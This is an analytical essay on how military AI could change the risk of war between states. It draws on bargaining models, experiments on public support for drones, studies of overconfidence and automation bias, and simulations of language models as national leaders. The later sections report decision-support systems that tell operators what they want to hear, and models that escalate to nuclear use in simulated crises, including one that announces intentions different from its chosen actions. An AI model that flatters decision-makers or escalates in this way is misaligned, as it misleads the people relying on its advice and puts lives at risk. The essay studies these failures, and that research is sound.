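| 0.02 | 0 and 0.20 | 0.79 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0.08 and 0.28 | 0.83 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 0 and 0.20, but A believes 0.08 and 0.28 | 0.83 | 65% |

When A's cost falls from 0.10 to 0.02, A demands more and the chance of war rises from 25 to 45 per cent. If B's lowest possible cost also rises by 0.08, the chance returns to 25 per cent, because B has more to lose by refusing, even though A demands still more. An advantage that only shifts costs from A to B therefore doesn't change the risk. If B's lowest possible cost rose by 0.12 instead, the risk would fall to 15 per cent, so an advantage that raises B's costs by more than it lowers A's makes war less likely.

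In the last row, A wrongly believes that its AI has increased the losses B would suffer in a war. A makes the high demand to an opponent that is more willing to fight than A thinks, and the chance of war reaches 65 per cent. The lower chance of war in the row above depends on A being right about B's losses, and a government could misjudge them for several reasons.

The formula does not include p, A's chance of victory. If AI raises that chance from 0.50 to 0.70 and both sides know it, A's demand rises by 0.20 and the risk stays the same. Only the costs and A's uncertainty about them affect the risk. Uncrewed boats that replace A's marines, for example, lower A's cost without changing B's, so they raise the risk. Software that lets A's missiles destroy more of B's ports raises B's cost, which lowers the risk if both sides understand what the software can do.

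It also means that a fall in the cost of war can be dangerous even if neither side has an edge. Suppose A's cost starts at 0.10 and B's lies between 0.08 and 0.28, which gives a 5 per cent chance of war. If both then replace soldiers with machines and each expects to lose 0.08 less, the chance rises to 45 per cent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' concern about similar states with autonomous weapons fits this case better than the case where one state leads.

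A has only a weak incentive to gamble. In the first two rows, it could demand exactly 0.70 and be sure of peace, because even the most determined B would accept that. Demanding more gains A on average only about 0.01 of the stake in the first row, for a 25 per cent risk of war, and about 0.04 in the second, for a 45 per cent risk. A slightly cautious government might pass up such small gains. The model therefore shows which way a lower cost of war pushes a government, but its exact percentages should not be read as forecasts.

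B could try to prevent the war by telling A its true cost of fighting. Fearon shows that this fails if B loses nothing by lying. B would claim to be determined whether or not it was, so A learns nothing and makes the same demand. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, B has to do something that a bluffing state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leader's reputation in public, but such acts can themselves bring war closer.

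*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) cites work by Fey and Kenkel which shows that a single take-it-or-leave-it demand is a robust way to study crises, even though diplomats normally trade many proposals. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, show more broadly that when the two sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, and a state's best strategy may involve a calculated risk of war. One method they mention is the fait accompli. For example, A could land troops on an empty beach overnight and leave B to decide whether to fight for it. A mediator with better bargaining rules would reduce some of these risks but not remove them all.

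### What the model leaves out

The model treats each state as a single person who bears the whole cost of a war. In reality, soldiers and civilians suffer most of the losses, and a leader may gain from a war that leaves the country worse off, so the decision to attack depends on the leader's own cost. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* includes this by giving leaders an electoral cost or benefit that depends on the deal they reach. If an elected leader fears military deaths above all, uncrewed forces may cut the leader's cost by far more than the country's, though experiments are needed to test how voters actually react. AI would reduce the cost less for an autocrat who never worried much about casualties. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* raises the separate worry that a dictator with powerful AI might hope to rule without other people's support, and so lose one reason to avoid an unpopular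 war.

The model also assumes that A and B can split the stake. If only the whole island can change hands, the bargaining range may contain no possible outcome, even when both sides know the odds and each other's costs. If p is 0.70 and war would cost B 0.10, fighting is worth 0.20 to B, so B won't hand over the island for nothing. A would rather fight than leave B in possession as long as A's cost is below 0.70. A fall in A's cost from 0.80 to 0.50 is therefore enough to turn peace into war.

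Fearon doubts that many disputes are inherently indivisible. States have often bought territory, as the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Mafia families have used lotteries to share out building contracts. Domestic politics is usually what prevents a split. No one in 1870 could have proposed that two princes take turns on the Spanish throne. Nationalism has also made it harder for governments to trade land than it was for kings, and an island may be indivisible in practice if schoolchildren in both countries are taught that it is theirs.

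A model with a single demand also leaves out the fact that states bargain repeatedly. Repetition can help avoid war, because a government that expects many similar disputes has a reputation to protect, so its threats are more believable and its rival has less to guess. But reputation can also be a reason to fight. If B gives up the island, other neighbours may conclude that B can't bear the losses of a war, and make demands of their own. To prevent this, B might fight even if the island is worth less than its likely losses. Fearon notes that people sometimes explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam in this way.

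The numbers here stay fixed while the two sides negotiate, and they leave out any expectation that A will grow stronger next year and any advantage from striking first. Either could lead to war even if both sides knew each other's strength and costs exactly.

### Whether AI could narrow the disagreement

AI might also help governments predict wars, and some writers expect this to keep the peace. In the mutual-optimism example, if better forecasts moved A's estimate from 0.70 to 0.64 and B's from 0.55 to 0.60, the gap would shrink to 0.04. Even with A's cost at 0.02, both sides could then accept a settlement between 0.62 and 0.70. Better knowledge of B's resolve would also remove the other danger. If A knew B's cost, it would demand exactly as much as B was willing to give up, and B would accept.

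The best evidence that states fight less when they can see more of what their rivals are doing comes from satellites. Early and Gartzke examined military disputes with high casualties between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either state had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they explain that satellites make surprise attacks harder. This study gives only indirect support to the hope that better prediction would make war less likely, because deterring surprise attacks is different from bringing two states' estimates of their odds of winning closer together. Satellites also show forces already in place, whereas a forecast has to cover battles not yet fought. Countries with satellites in those decades also tended to be rich and powerful, which makes it harder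 to tell how much of the effect came from the satellites.

B would have good reason to make itself hard to predict. In the final-demand example, a B with a cost of 0.15 faces a demand of only 0.79 when A is unsure of that cost, although it would have conceded up to 0.85. If A learned B's cost, B would lose that difference. So B gains from hiding its cost, buying decoys and changing its plans at random, and A would have to keep improving its forecasts just to know as much as before. If only A has the forecasts, they also add to what A knows and B doesn't. A can announce that its software predicts a nine-day victory, but B will suspect a bluff, because A would say the same whatever the software predicted. To avoid this, both sides would need to trust the same forecast, or at least be able to check each other's.

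Writers on the forum LessWrong have applied Fearon's model to AI and mostly expect the information problem to get worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* predicts that a rival's AI will become even harder to judge from outside once developers keep their best models for internal use, though spies inside the leading project would help. The post concludes that more openness probably lowers the risk of war, but warns that a country might be frightened by what it learns about its rival's progress. Fearon's model allows for both results, because openness settles disagreement about the current balance of power but can also reveal that the balance is about to change.

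*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the same kind of model for a conflict between people and AGI. It lists differences in how humans and AIs analyse information as one obstacle to agreement. A and B might face a similar obstacle if each relied on its own system, trained on its own data. Both governments could have identical photographs of the strait and still receive different odds from their systems.

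AI could also help states to reveal secrets safely. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests a trusted AI inspector that could confirm one fact about a rival's arsenal without revealing anything else. It lists such inspections and automated negotiation among the most promising projects, but expects the dangers to arrive before the tools are good enough. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AGI could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it until the counterpart understood the AGI's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study a formal version of this idea, in which computer agents can disclose private information under set conditions. These proposals concern bargaining between programs. For them to help A and B, each cabinet would have to let a machine disclose its military secrets to an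 enemy and believe what the enemy's machine disclosed.

*Freeing Thucydides* argues that trust of this kind need not be complete. Rivals might have AI systems check and enforce a deal, and accept some remaining uncertainty because a settlement would be so much better than the alternative. One reader objected that rising stakes could make uncertainty intolerable and end in war. A fall in the cost of war may create another difficulty, because in the model the advantage of a settlement over war is cA + cB, which shrinks as either cost falls. With costs of 0.10 each, A and B could tolerate an inspection that left their estimates 15 points apart. If A's cost fell to 0.02 and B's stayed the same, that inspection would not be accurate enough.

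## Whether fewer casualties make the public readier for war

If State A lands uncrewed boats instead of marines, its leaders may expect less opposition from voters. In 1995, the American pilot Scott O'Grady spent six days evading enemy forces after his aircraft went down over Bosnia, and his rescue was major news. When the United States lost a Predator drone there that August, far fewer people noticed.

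Critics have long argued that drones make wars easier to start. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, found no strong evidence either way, so they tested the idea on Americans. Each participant read a randomly assigned version of an invented news story about a planned American attack. If two versions differ only in the weapon, any difference in average support should come from the weapon.

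### Drones and ground troops

One story described a US plan to attack al Qaeda training camps in Yemen with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, depending on the version. The polling company YouGov put it to a representative sample of 1,000 US adults. Many people supported the attack in each version. The odds that a participant gave the strongest support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. If 40 per cent of the drone group had chosen that answer, about 32 per cent of the paratrooper group would have. Drones were no more popular than crewed aircraft. A repeat with 1,202 people recruited online gave similar results.

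Participants expected a ground attack to cause more American casualties, but they thought all three methods were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. The lower risk to soldiers is therefore the most likely reason they preferred drones.

The purpose of the attack affected support more than the method did. In a larger experiment, Walsh and Schulzke combined the three methods with four missions, and about 300 people read each of the twelve stories. Using ground troops instead of drones cut the likelihood of support by 15 to 20 percentage points when the aim was to stop Yemen firing on oil tankers, save a friendly government from rebels or protect ethnic minorities from the army. The drop was about half as large when the aim was to stop terrorists planning to attack the United States. Participants supported ground troops against terrorists more than they supported drones for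 any of the other missions. Between 20 and 40 per cent opposed drone attacks even though no American would be in danger.

Walsh later cast doubt on even this modest effect. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) point out that governments may choose drones for the conflicts that are most dangerous for troops, so people who read that the government chose drones may also picture the conflict differently. In three new experiments, they told participants that the weather had decided between drones and troops, and support no longer differed between the two. For small attacks, then, taking soldiers out of danger adds between 0 and 20 points of support. That could tip a close decision but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

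### Whether safety makes people careless

People with insurance sometimes take less care because somebody else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Sarah Kreps and John Kaag argue that drones create it in war, because the country using them no longer suffers the full consequences of fighting. If they are right, people are likely to care less about peaceful alternatives when an attack puts none of their own soldiers at risk.

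Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about Iraqi troops defending a bridge against militants. Half the participants read that alternatives to an American attack, such as flying in more Iraqi troops, were likely to work, and the other half read that they were unlikely to work. Good alternatives made people 10 to 20 per cent less likely to support the attack, and the effect was similar for drones, crewed aircraft and ground troops. A's voters might likewise prefer a lease on the island to an invasion by machines if they know a lease is on offer, but a government that wants a war has reason not to mention it.

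Precise weapons may even make the public less tolerant of civilian deaths. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, people led to expect few civilian deaths felt more regret than people who had expected more, although the same number of civilians died. If A's government promises that its AI can distinguish soldiers from fishermen, it may face a stronger political backlash when the software makes a mistake.

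### Weapons that choose their own targets

A person steers the drones in these stories, but AI could also let weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes an American experiment from 2015. Support for autonomous weapons was 61 per cent when the story presented them as protecting US soldiers and working better than the alternatives, and 41 per cent when it presented them as offensive and no more effective. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, based on a large sample of Americans, found that support also depended heavily on how error-prone people thought the weapons were compared with human-operated ones.

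The most recent international evidence is from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. People who expected AI to benefit society were the most supportive of its military use, and hawkish people also tended to support it. Those who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive too, perhaps because they thought their country needed it to keep up with rivals.

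This objection to autonomous killing might not restrain A. An officer in a distant city could approve every shot, keeping a human in control and A's soldiers out of danger. The survey also measured only whether respondents considered these uses appropriate, and someone can approve of military AI without wanting a war.

The public may accept cyberattacks even more readily. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* describes an experiment in which people supported cyberattacks more than any other kind of attack, probably because they thought them less destructive and less likely to escalate. Expected harm to civilians reduced support for a strike more than any other factor. If A opened its campaign with a cyberattack that switched off B's radars, A's voters might hardly think of it as the start of a war, even though B's government would.

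*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that existing experiments rely almost entirely on Americans and often use terrorists as the target, which may inflate approval. State B is not a terrorist group, and some of A's voters may have relatives or business partners there.

### Casualties and the prospect of victory

The belief that deaths turn the public against a war owes much to the political scientist John Mueller, who found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as American casualties rose, most steeply at the beginning. In *Success Matters*, by contrast, Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler (2005) conclude from polls about the Iraq war that people tolerate military deaths if they think the war is right and, above all, if they expect it to succeed.

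If that is correct, an AI advantage could raise public support for war in a way that the drone experiments did not capture. Walsh and Schulzke's participants thought drones no more likely to succeed than other weapons, so expectations of victory did not add to support for drones. A's government would be asking the public to support a nine-day campaign that its generals expect to win. Voters who believed the forecast might expect fewer deaths and also be willing to accept more than before. AI would then weaken the restraint on war even if many soldiers still had to fight.

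The same belief could make support for the war fragile. If B still held the island after five weeks, voters would have reason to doubt the forecast and might turn against the war. But they might also want to continue so that the dead had not died for nothing, a motive that some researchers think helped sustain support for the war in Iraq. A forecast of a short war could therefore lead a country into a war that its public might not quickly stop supporting.

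Not all the evidence supports the emphasis on success. In an early experiment by Walsh, described in The American Prospect, a high chance of failure reduced support for an attack only slightly, while likely civilian deaths reduced it most. But the participants were not a random sample, and the attack was a small strike on a militant group. Failure in such a strike would harm a country far less than a failed war against another state, and voters probably care more about the prospect of defeat when defeat would hurt them.

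Other researchers doubt that voters weigh costs and benefits, and think most people adopt the view of the politicians they already support. If so, falling casualties would matter mainly by changing what politicians are willing to recommend. Politicians may be especially sensitive to casualties, because research that Walsh and Schulzke review suggests that American leaders underestimate the public's tolerance for military deaths. Machines could therefore remove a restraint that rests partly on this misjudgment, and that would affect A's decision to attack as much as a real change in public opinion would.

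### Cheap force and credible threats

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks that being able to use force with little sacrifice could make a state's threats work better, so it would need to carry them out less often. A state normally has to sacrifice something for its signals to be believed, but Zegart (2014) suggests that drones may make signals that require little sacrifice more effective than sending troops.

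Her argument rests on how long a country can keep fighting. In a passage quoted in Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015), she writes that "the true test of political resolve is not initiating combat but sustaining it". America's opponents used to expect public pressure to bring its troops home eventually. Drones have no families to demand their return, and AI and automatic refuelling could keep them in the air for as long as it takes to win. Some opponents have counted on American impatience. During a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, a Chinese official told the Americans that their conduct in Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia showed they lacked the will to fight.

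Zegart also surveyed 259 foreign military officers. She concluded that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed, and that drones can demonstrate resolve in new ways. The officers' views are useful evidence because officers advise the governments that receive threats, but a survey cannot show whether those governments would back down in a crisis.

Her argument applies best to unequal opponents. According to Stanford FSI's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, she expects armed drones to produce credible threats against states and groups that lack them. But B has its own drones and can shoot down A's. B might believe that A would keep sending drones for years and still doubt that A would send marines if the drones failed. B can learn little from a drone threat about whether A would risk its people, because A could make the threat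 without intending to do so.

Effective coercion also requires a promise to stop if the other side complies. Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), argue that drones are poor tools for coercion, even against terrorists. Drones can inflict heavy harm, but constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it hard to make clear threats or give convincing assurances of restraint. If A's drones kept circling the island after B had made a concession, B would have reason to expect another demand.

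The RAND dissertation on robots and war, which models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, suggests a different way to make threats credible. It recommends that the United States use new technology to improve its chances of winning and to mobilise more cheaply, and puts less value on making the fighting cheaper. On that view, A's ability to win and to arrive in time does more to deter B than saving money on each day of combat.

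### From small strikes to a great-power war

Walsh and Schulzke's experiments all involve opponents much weaker than the United States. Using drones to strike a camp in Yemen avoids almost every likely American death. A could not protect its people as completely in a war with B, which can sink crewed warships and hit ports and cities. Suppose A's generals expect to lose 1,000 marines on the beaches and 4,000 sailors, dockworkers and other civilians to B's missiles. Replacing the marines with machines would save the 1,000 marines but not the other 4,000 people. A would also still lose its trade with B, and perhaps the support of allies who did not want the war.

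The experiments may understate the appeal of drones in a larger war, though. Participants saw little difference between drones and crewed aircraft, probably because militants can rarely shoot down an American jet. B could shoot down many, so voters might care much more whether an aircraft had a pilot inside. Walsh and Schulzke make this point, but add that the drones of the time were also easier to shoot down than crewed aircraft.

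The story about oil tankers is closest to the island case, because the opponent was a state and the United States was not under attack. In that story, support was 15 to 20 points higher for using drones than for sending troops. If A's voters considered the island vital, they would probably accept more casualties, so drones would add less support. Machines therefore make the most difference in disputes that voters would not otherwise consider worth soldiers' lives.

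Before a war, voters can react only to the losses they expect. If A's government talks about uncrewed boats but never mentions the ports that B's missiles could hit, people may judge the invasion much as they would judge a drone strike. B's missiles would then reduce public support for the invasion only after they had landed.

### Leaders who do not face elections

Autocrats have less reason to fear bereaved voters, but they may want machines for other reasons. War on the Rocks describes research showing that autocratic leaders are especially likely to seek armed drones. Soldiers have often refused to fire on their fellow citizens, and drones reduce the number of soldiers who have to obey such an order. People loyal to the regime can also supervise the drones from one place. In 2015, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, predicted that authoritarian governments that distrust their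 own people would turn to fully automated weapons.

These arguments are about repression at home, but they may also apply to war abroad if a ruler worries that conscripts will desert or that generals will refuse a reckless order. Machines would remove the army's restraint on such a ruler.

Public opinion may still matter in these countries, though how much is unclear. The RAND experiment on Russian opinion found no sign that robots would make a rival's public more willing to go to war, but it tested only one hypothetical conflict. The same dissertation identifies three ways in which autonomous weapons could encourage America's competitors to use force against a third country: better prospects of success, lower economic costs and greater political benefits from fighting. According to the dissertation, each would add only a little to the incentive, and none is certain. The first two would appeal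 even to a ruler who had never worried about casualties.

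## Why leaders may overestimate an AI advantage

State A's cabinet can only estimate its chance of winning a war. Its generals base that estimate on exercises, intelligence reports and, increasingly, software output. An estimate that is too high can lead to war, especially if State B does not share it.

### Why military AI is hard to measure

As Kreps points out, a rival cannot count AI programs as it counts missiles. A's officers can at least run their own software, but they mostly learn how it performs in tests. Suppose A's landing is safe only if the software finds all ten of B's missile boats, and each search is independent of the others. If the software finds each boat 95 per cent of the time in peacetime images, it finds all ten about 60 per cent of the time. If camouflage nets, dummies and bad weather cut the rate for each boat to 70 per cent, it finds all ten about 3 per cent of the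 time. A's cabinet would see the 95 per cent figure in the test report, but nobody would know the wartime figure until the fleet had sailed.

Efficiency figures can mislead too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets in sensor data. With it, twenty people did about as much as a targeting cell with more than two thousand support staff had done in the Iraq war. A's cabinet could not work out its chance of winning from that saving in staff.

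Secrecy makes comparison harder still. A's analysts know about their own country's classified projects, but they know about B's only if spies have uncovered them. Careful analysts allow for what they cannot see, but they have to guess how much. CSIS ran a series of crisis simulations in early 2023 to study this problem. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers varied how much the players knew about a rival great power's use of AI.

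Kahn and colleagues cite Israel's use of decision-support systems in Gaza, Ukraine's against Russia and the United States' against Iran. These wars offer some evidence of how well such systems work, but a system that worked in one of them might still fail in a war between great powers, against an opponent with equally good sensors, jammers and programmers.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, adds that some causes of victory cannot be measured. The Global Firepower Ranking compares 145 armed forces by their size, equipment, finances, geography and natural resources, but morale, will and luck also decide wars. Renic fears that software will lead governments to concentrate on what they can count. A's software may have data on the range of every missile on the island but no useful data on how long the garrison would hold out without food.

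Uncertainty of this kind does not by itself make leaders overconfident, since a cautious cabinet might distrust any weapon untested in battle. Premise 2 therefore also requires a reason to expect leaders to overestimate their advantage.

### Claims that the leader in AI will dominate

Some leaders have made very large claims about AI. In September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, though he added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. China's 2019 defence white paper was more restrained, stating that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese defence experts worried that technical problems would limit China's use of military AI.

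These statements are weak evidence of what leaders privately believe, because a president may make them to encourage students to take up engineering or to get parliament to approve a budget. Leaders may also believe that the eventual winner in AI will dominate without believing that their own country is already ahead. Believing that the winner will dominate mainly encourages a government to spend more on AI. It encourages an attack only if the government also believes that it has won or is about to lose.

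Companies also encourage enthusiasm for military AI. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes agreements that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made in late 2024 to supply AI models for American defence and security work. OpenAI's partner Anduril promised "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations". Erskine and Miller worry that people who use fluent chatbots come to imagine that the programs deliberate and seek the truth. A minister who believed this would expect good judgment from a system that only produces plausible text.

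### An experiment on confidence and attack

In 2006, Dominic Johnson and colleagues published an experiment on whether overconfident people are more likely to start a war. The Decision Lab's *Overconfidence* explains that 200 volunteers each led an imaginary country with newly discovered diamonds along a disputed border. The game had six rounds. In each, players could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, according to Bet On It's *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*. They also divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash reserves. Military spending and an element of chance decided the battles, and winners of the game received $10, according to a New Scientist report excerpted on Daily Kos.

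Before the game, the volunteers predicted their rank among the 200 players. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. Players who made unprovoked attacks predicted a rank of 60 on average, and those who avoided war predicted 75, according to Innovation Principles (2006), which reprinted part of the same report. Men tended to be more overconfident than women. Those who expected to do best tended to do worst, so skill does not explain their confidence.

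The experiment shows a link between confidence and attack but doesn't prove that one causes the other. Johnson and colleagues did not randomly assign players to be more or less confident, so an aggressive temperament could explain both the high predictions and the attacks. The players also stood to lose at most a small prize, whereas A's cabinet would be risking the country's ports and perhaps its cities.

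The players who avoided war were overconfident too, by about 25 places, which makes it hard to explain wars by overconfidence alone. A commentary from RSIS (2023), a research school in Singapore, argues that states systematically overestimate their power. If they always do, this cannot explain why only some disputes lead to war. AI makes war more likely through overconfidence only if it increases the error, for example by giving leaders a new and impressive reason to believe what they already wanted to believe.

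Johnson and two co-authors write in *Fortune Favours the Bold* that overconfidence makes people expect smaller losses from war as well as larger gains, and that the bias seems to be stronger in groups and states than in individuals. A cabinet that overrates its ship-finding software expects to win more often and to lose fewer ships, so the same mistake supports both premise 2 and premise 3.

### Whether officers trust software too much

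People who work with automated advice sometimes rely on it more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or reject it despite good evidence that it is reliable (algorithm aversion). Both errors have led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes how errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew had rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

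Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, and some then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most experience. A minister who has used a chatbot and heard a few briefings may therefore be more likely to over-rely on AI than one who has never used it.

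Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. After five practice rounds, each participant classified ten aircraft by the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. Participants then received advice that was correct or incorrect at random, and could change their answers. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

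In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets did so 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets had also done better in the practice rounds and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

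Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than over-trust. This finding is less secure, because the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had answered correctly, received matching advice from the AI and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

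Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) separately describes a study that found strong aversion to algorithmic advice, especially when an attack could cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the advice reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. If A's ministers react similarly, they may question the nine-day forecast most closely when they foresee heavy civilian deaths.

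Other results point towards too much trust. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible for recognising aircraft, because testers can check each answer. But a program that forecasts wars could also be described as extensively tested even if its makers had tested it only on exercises. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A's officers may trust their software's forecast of how B will react to an invasion because the software has correctly found fishing boats every day for a year.

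Aircraft recognition also differs from a decision to go to war because the participants had no reason to hope that an aircraft was hostile, while ministers who have promised voters the island have a strong reason to hope that the landing will work.

### Advice that agrees with the person asking

An AI system that tends to agree with its users can make leaders overestimate their advantage even more. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that military systems may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by giving low estimates of collateral damage when accurate ones would complicate a mission. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reports a Princeton University study in which ordinary conversations with a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. Showing people only evidence that supported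 their opinion had a similar effect.

Suppose A's cabinet thinks the landing plan has an even chance of being sound. A useful program approves 90 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of bad ones, so its approval should raise the cabinet's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent. A flattering program approves 90 per cent of sound plans and 85 per cent of bad ones, so its approval should raise the cabinet's confidence only to about 51 per cent. The two programs could produce identical reports. If ministers mistake the flattering program for the useful one, they will be about 24 points more confident in the plan than they should be.

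When software agrees with a leader, its agreement can look impartial because it has no career to protect. Human advisers flatter leaders too, and a general who fears for his job may be worse than any program, but ministers know that generals have careers at stake and may discount what they say. Erskine and Miller add that leaders might wrongly hold a program responsible for the results of its advice. A prime minister who could blame the software for a failed invasion would have less reason to question the forecast beforehand.

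### What moves a language model towards invasion

Substantial research on language models in military crises began around 2024. Stanford HAI described a simulation in which all five models tested escalated to some degree, and *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Neither design could isolate what makes a model more likely to choose to fight.

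In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to act as the leader of a nuclear power in five scenarios. In one, Country A claims a self-governing island, and its military commission proposes missile strikes followed by a landing that would take the capital within two weeks. Each scenario contained seven facts with two possible values each, which gave 128 versions. Chupilkin ran every version 100 times, for 64,000 answers in all. Each answer rated the leader's willingness to invade within a month from 0 to 100.

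The average score was about 35. The table shows how many points each change added or removed.

| Change in the facts | All five scenarios | Island scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of quick victory rises from 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 | +20.0 |
| Domestic support rises from 25% to 65% | +25.6 | +23.1 |
| International condemnation becomes universal | −8.9 | −10.5 |
| Own military deaths rise from 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 | −5.2 |
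| Economic loss rises from 2% of GDP or less to 5% or more | −6.5 | −5.6 |
| Civilian deaths rise from 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 | −5.1 |

In the island scenario, better odds of victory changed the score almost four times as much as at least 9,000 extra deaths among the invader's own forces. For a model like this, overestimating the odds of victory is therefore more dangerous than underestimating military deaths. Across all the scenarios, high military deaths lowered the score by 10.4 points when victory was likely but by only 4.8 when it was unlikely, so the prospect of few deaths mattered most when the odds of victory were already good.

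The comparison depends on the values that Chupilkin chose. If the higher death toll had been 500,000, or the scenarios had mentioned a nuclear strike on A's capital, the expected losses might have outweighed every other factor. The scenarios also gave the model the odds of victory as fact. In a real cabinet, staff would have to estimate those odds, and any excess optimism in their estimate would carry over into the model's recommendation.

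Chupilkin then gave one scenario, a war over a sphere of influence, to four other models. Higher domestic support made every model more willing to invade, which partly supports his description of the results as remarkably consistent. But the average score ranged from 2.1 for GPT-4o to 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less willing to invade when victory was more likely. Two governments could therefore get opposite advice on the same question because they had bought different products. All five models are now old, so the study is more useful as a method for checking an AI adviser than as a description of current ones.

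### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the player whose choice was replaced knew.

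Both sides used nuclear signals such as alerts in 95 per cent of the games. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because simulated accidents worsened choices that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

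In several games, the outcome depended on the kind of mistake premise 2 describes. In one, Claude held a large territorial lead on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini predicted that its "95% nuclear superiority" would deter GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. In both games, the leading side predicted restraint despite noticing a warning sign.

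In a game against itself, Claude wrote that its intellectual approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics", but in the same turn it escalated to the level of a strategic nuclear threat. A's cabinet should therefore not be reassured by a forecast just because it comes with a paragraph about the program's limits.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Opponents that had learned to expect caution from it were unprepared for the change. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because each deadline was part of a particular scenario. The sample is also small, with 21 games across seven scenarios and three models.

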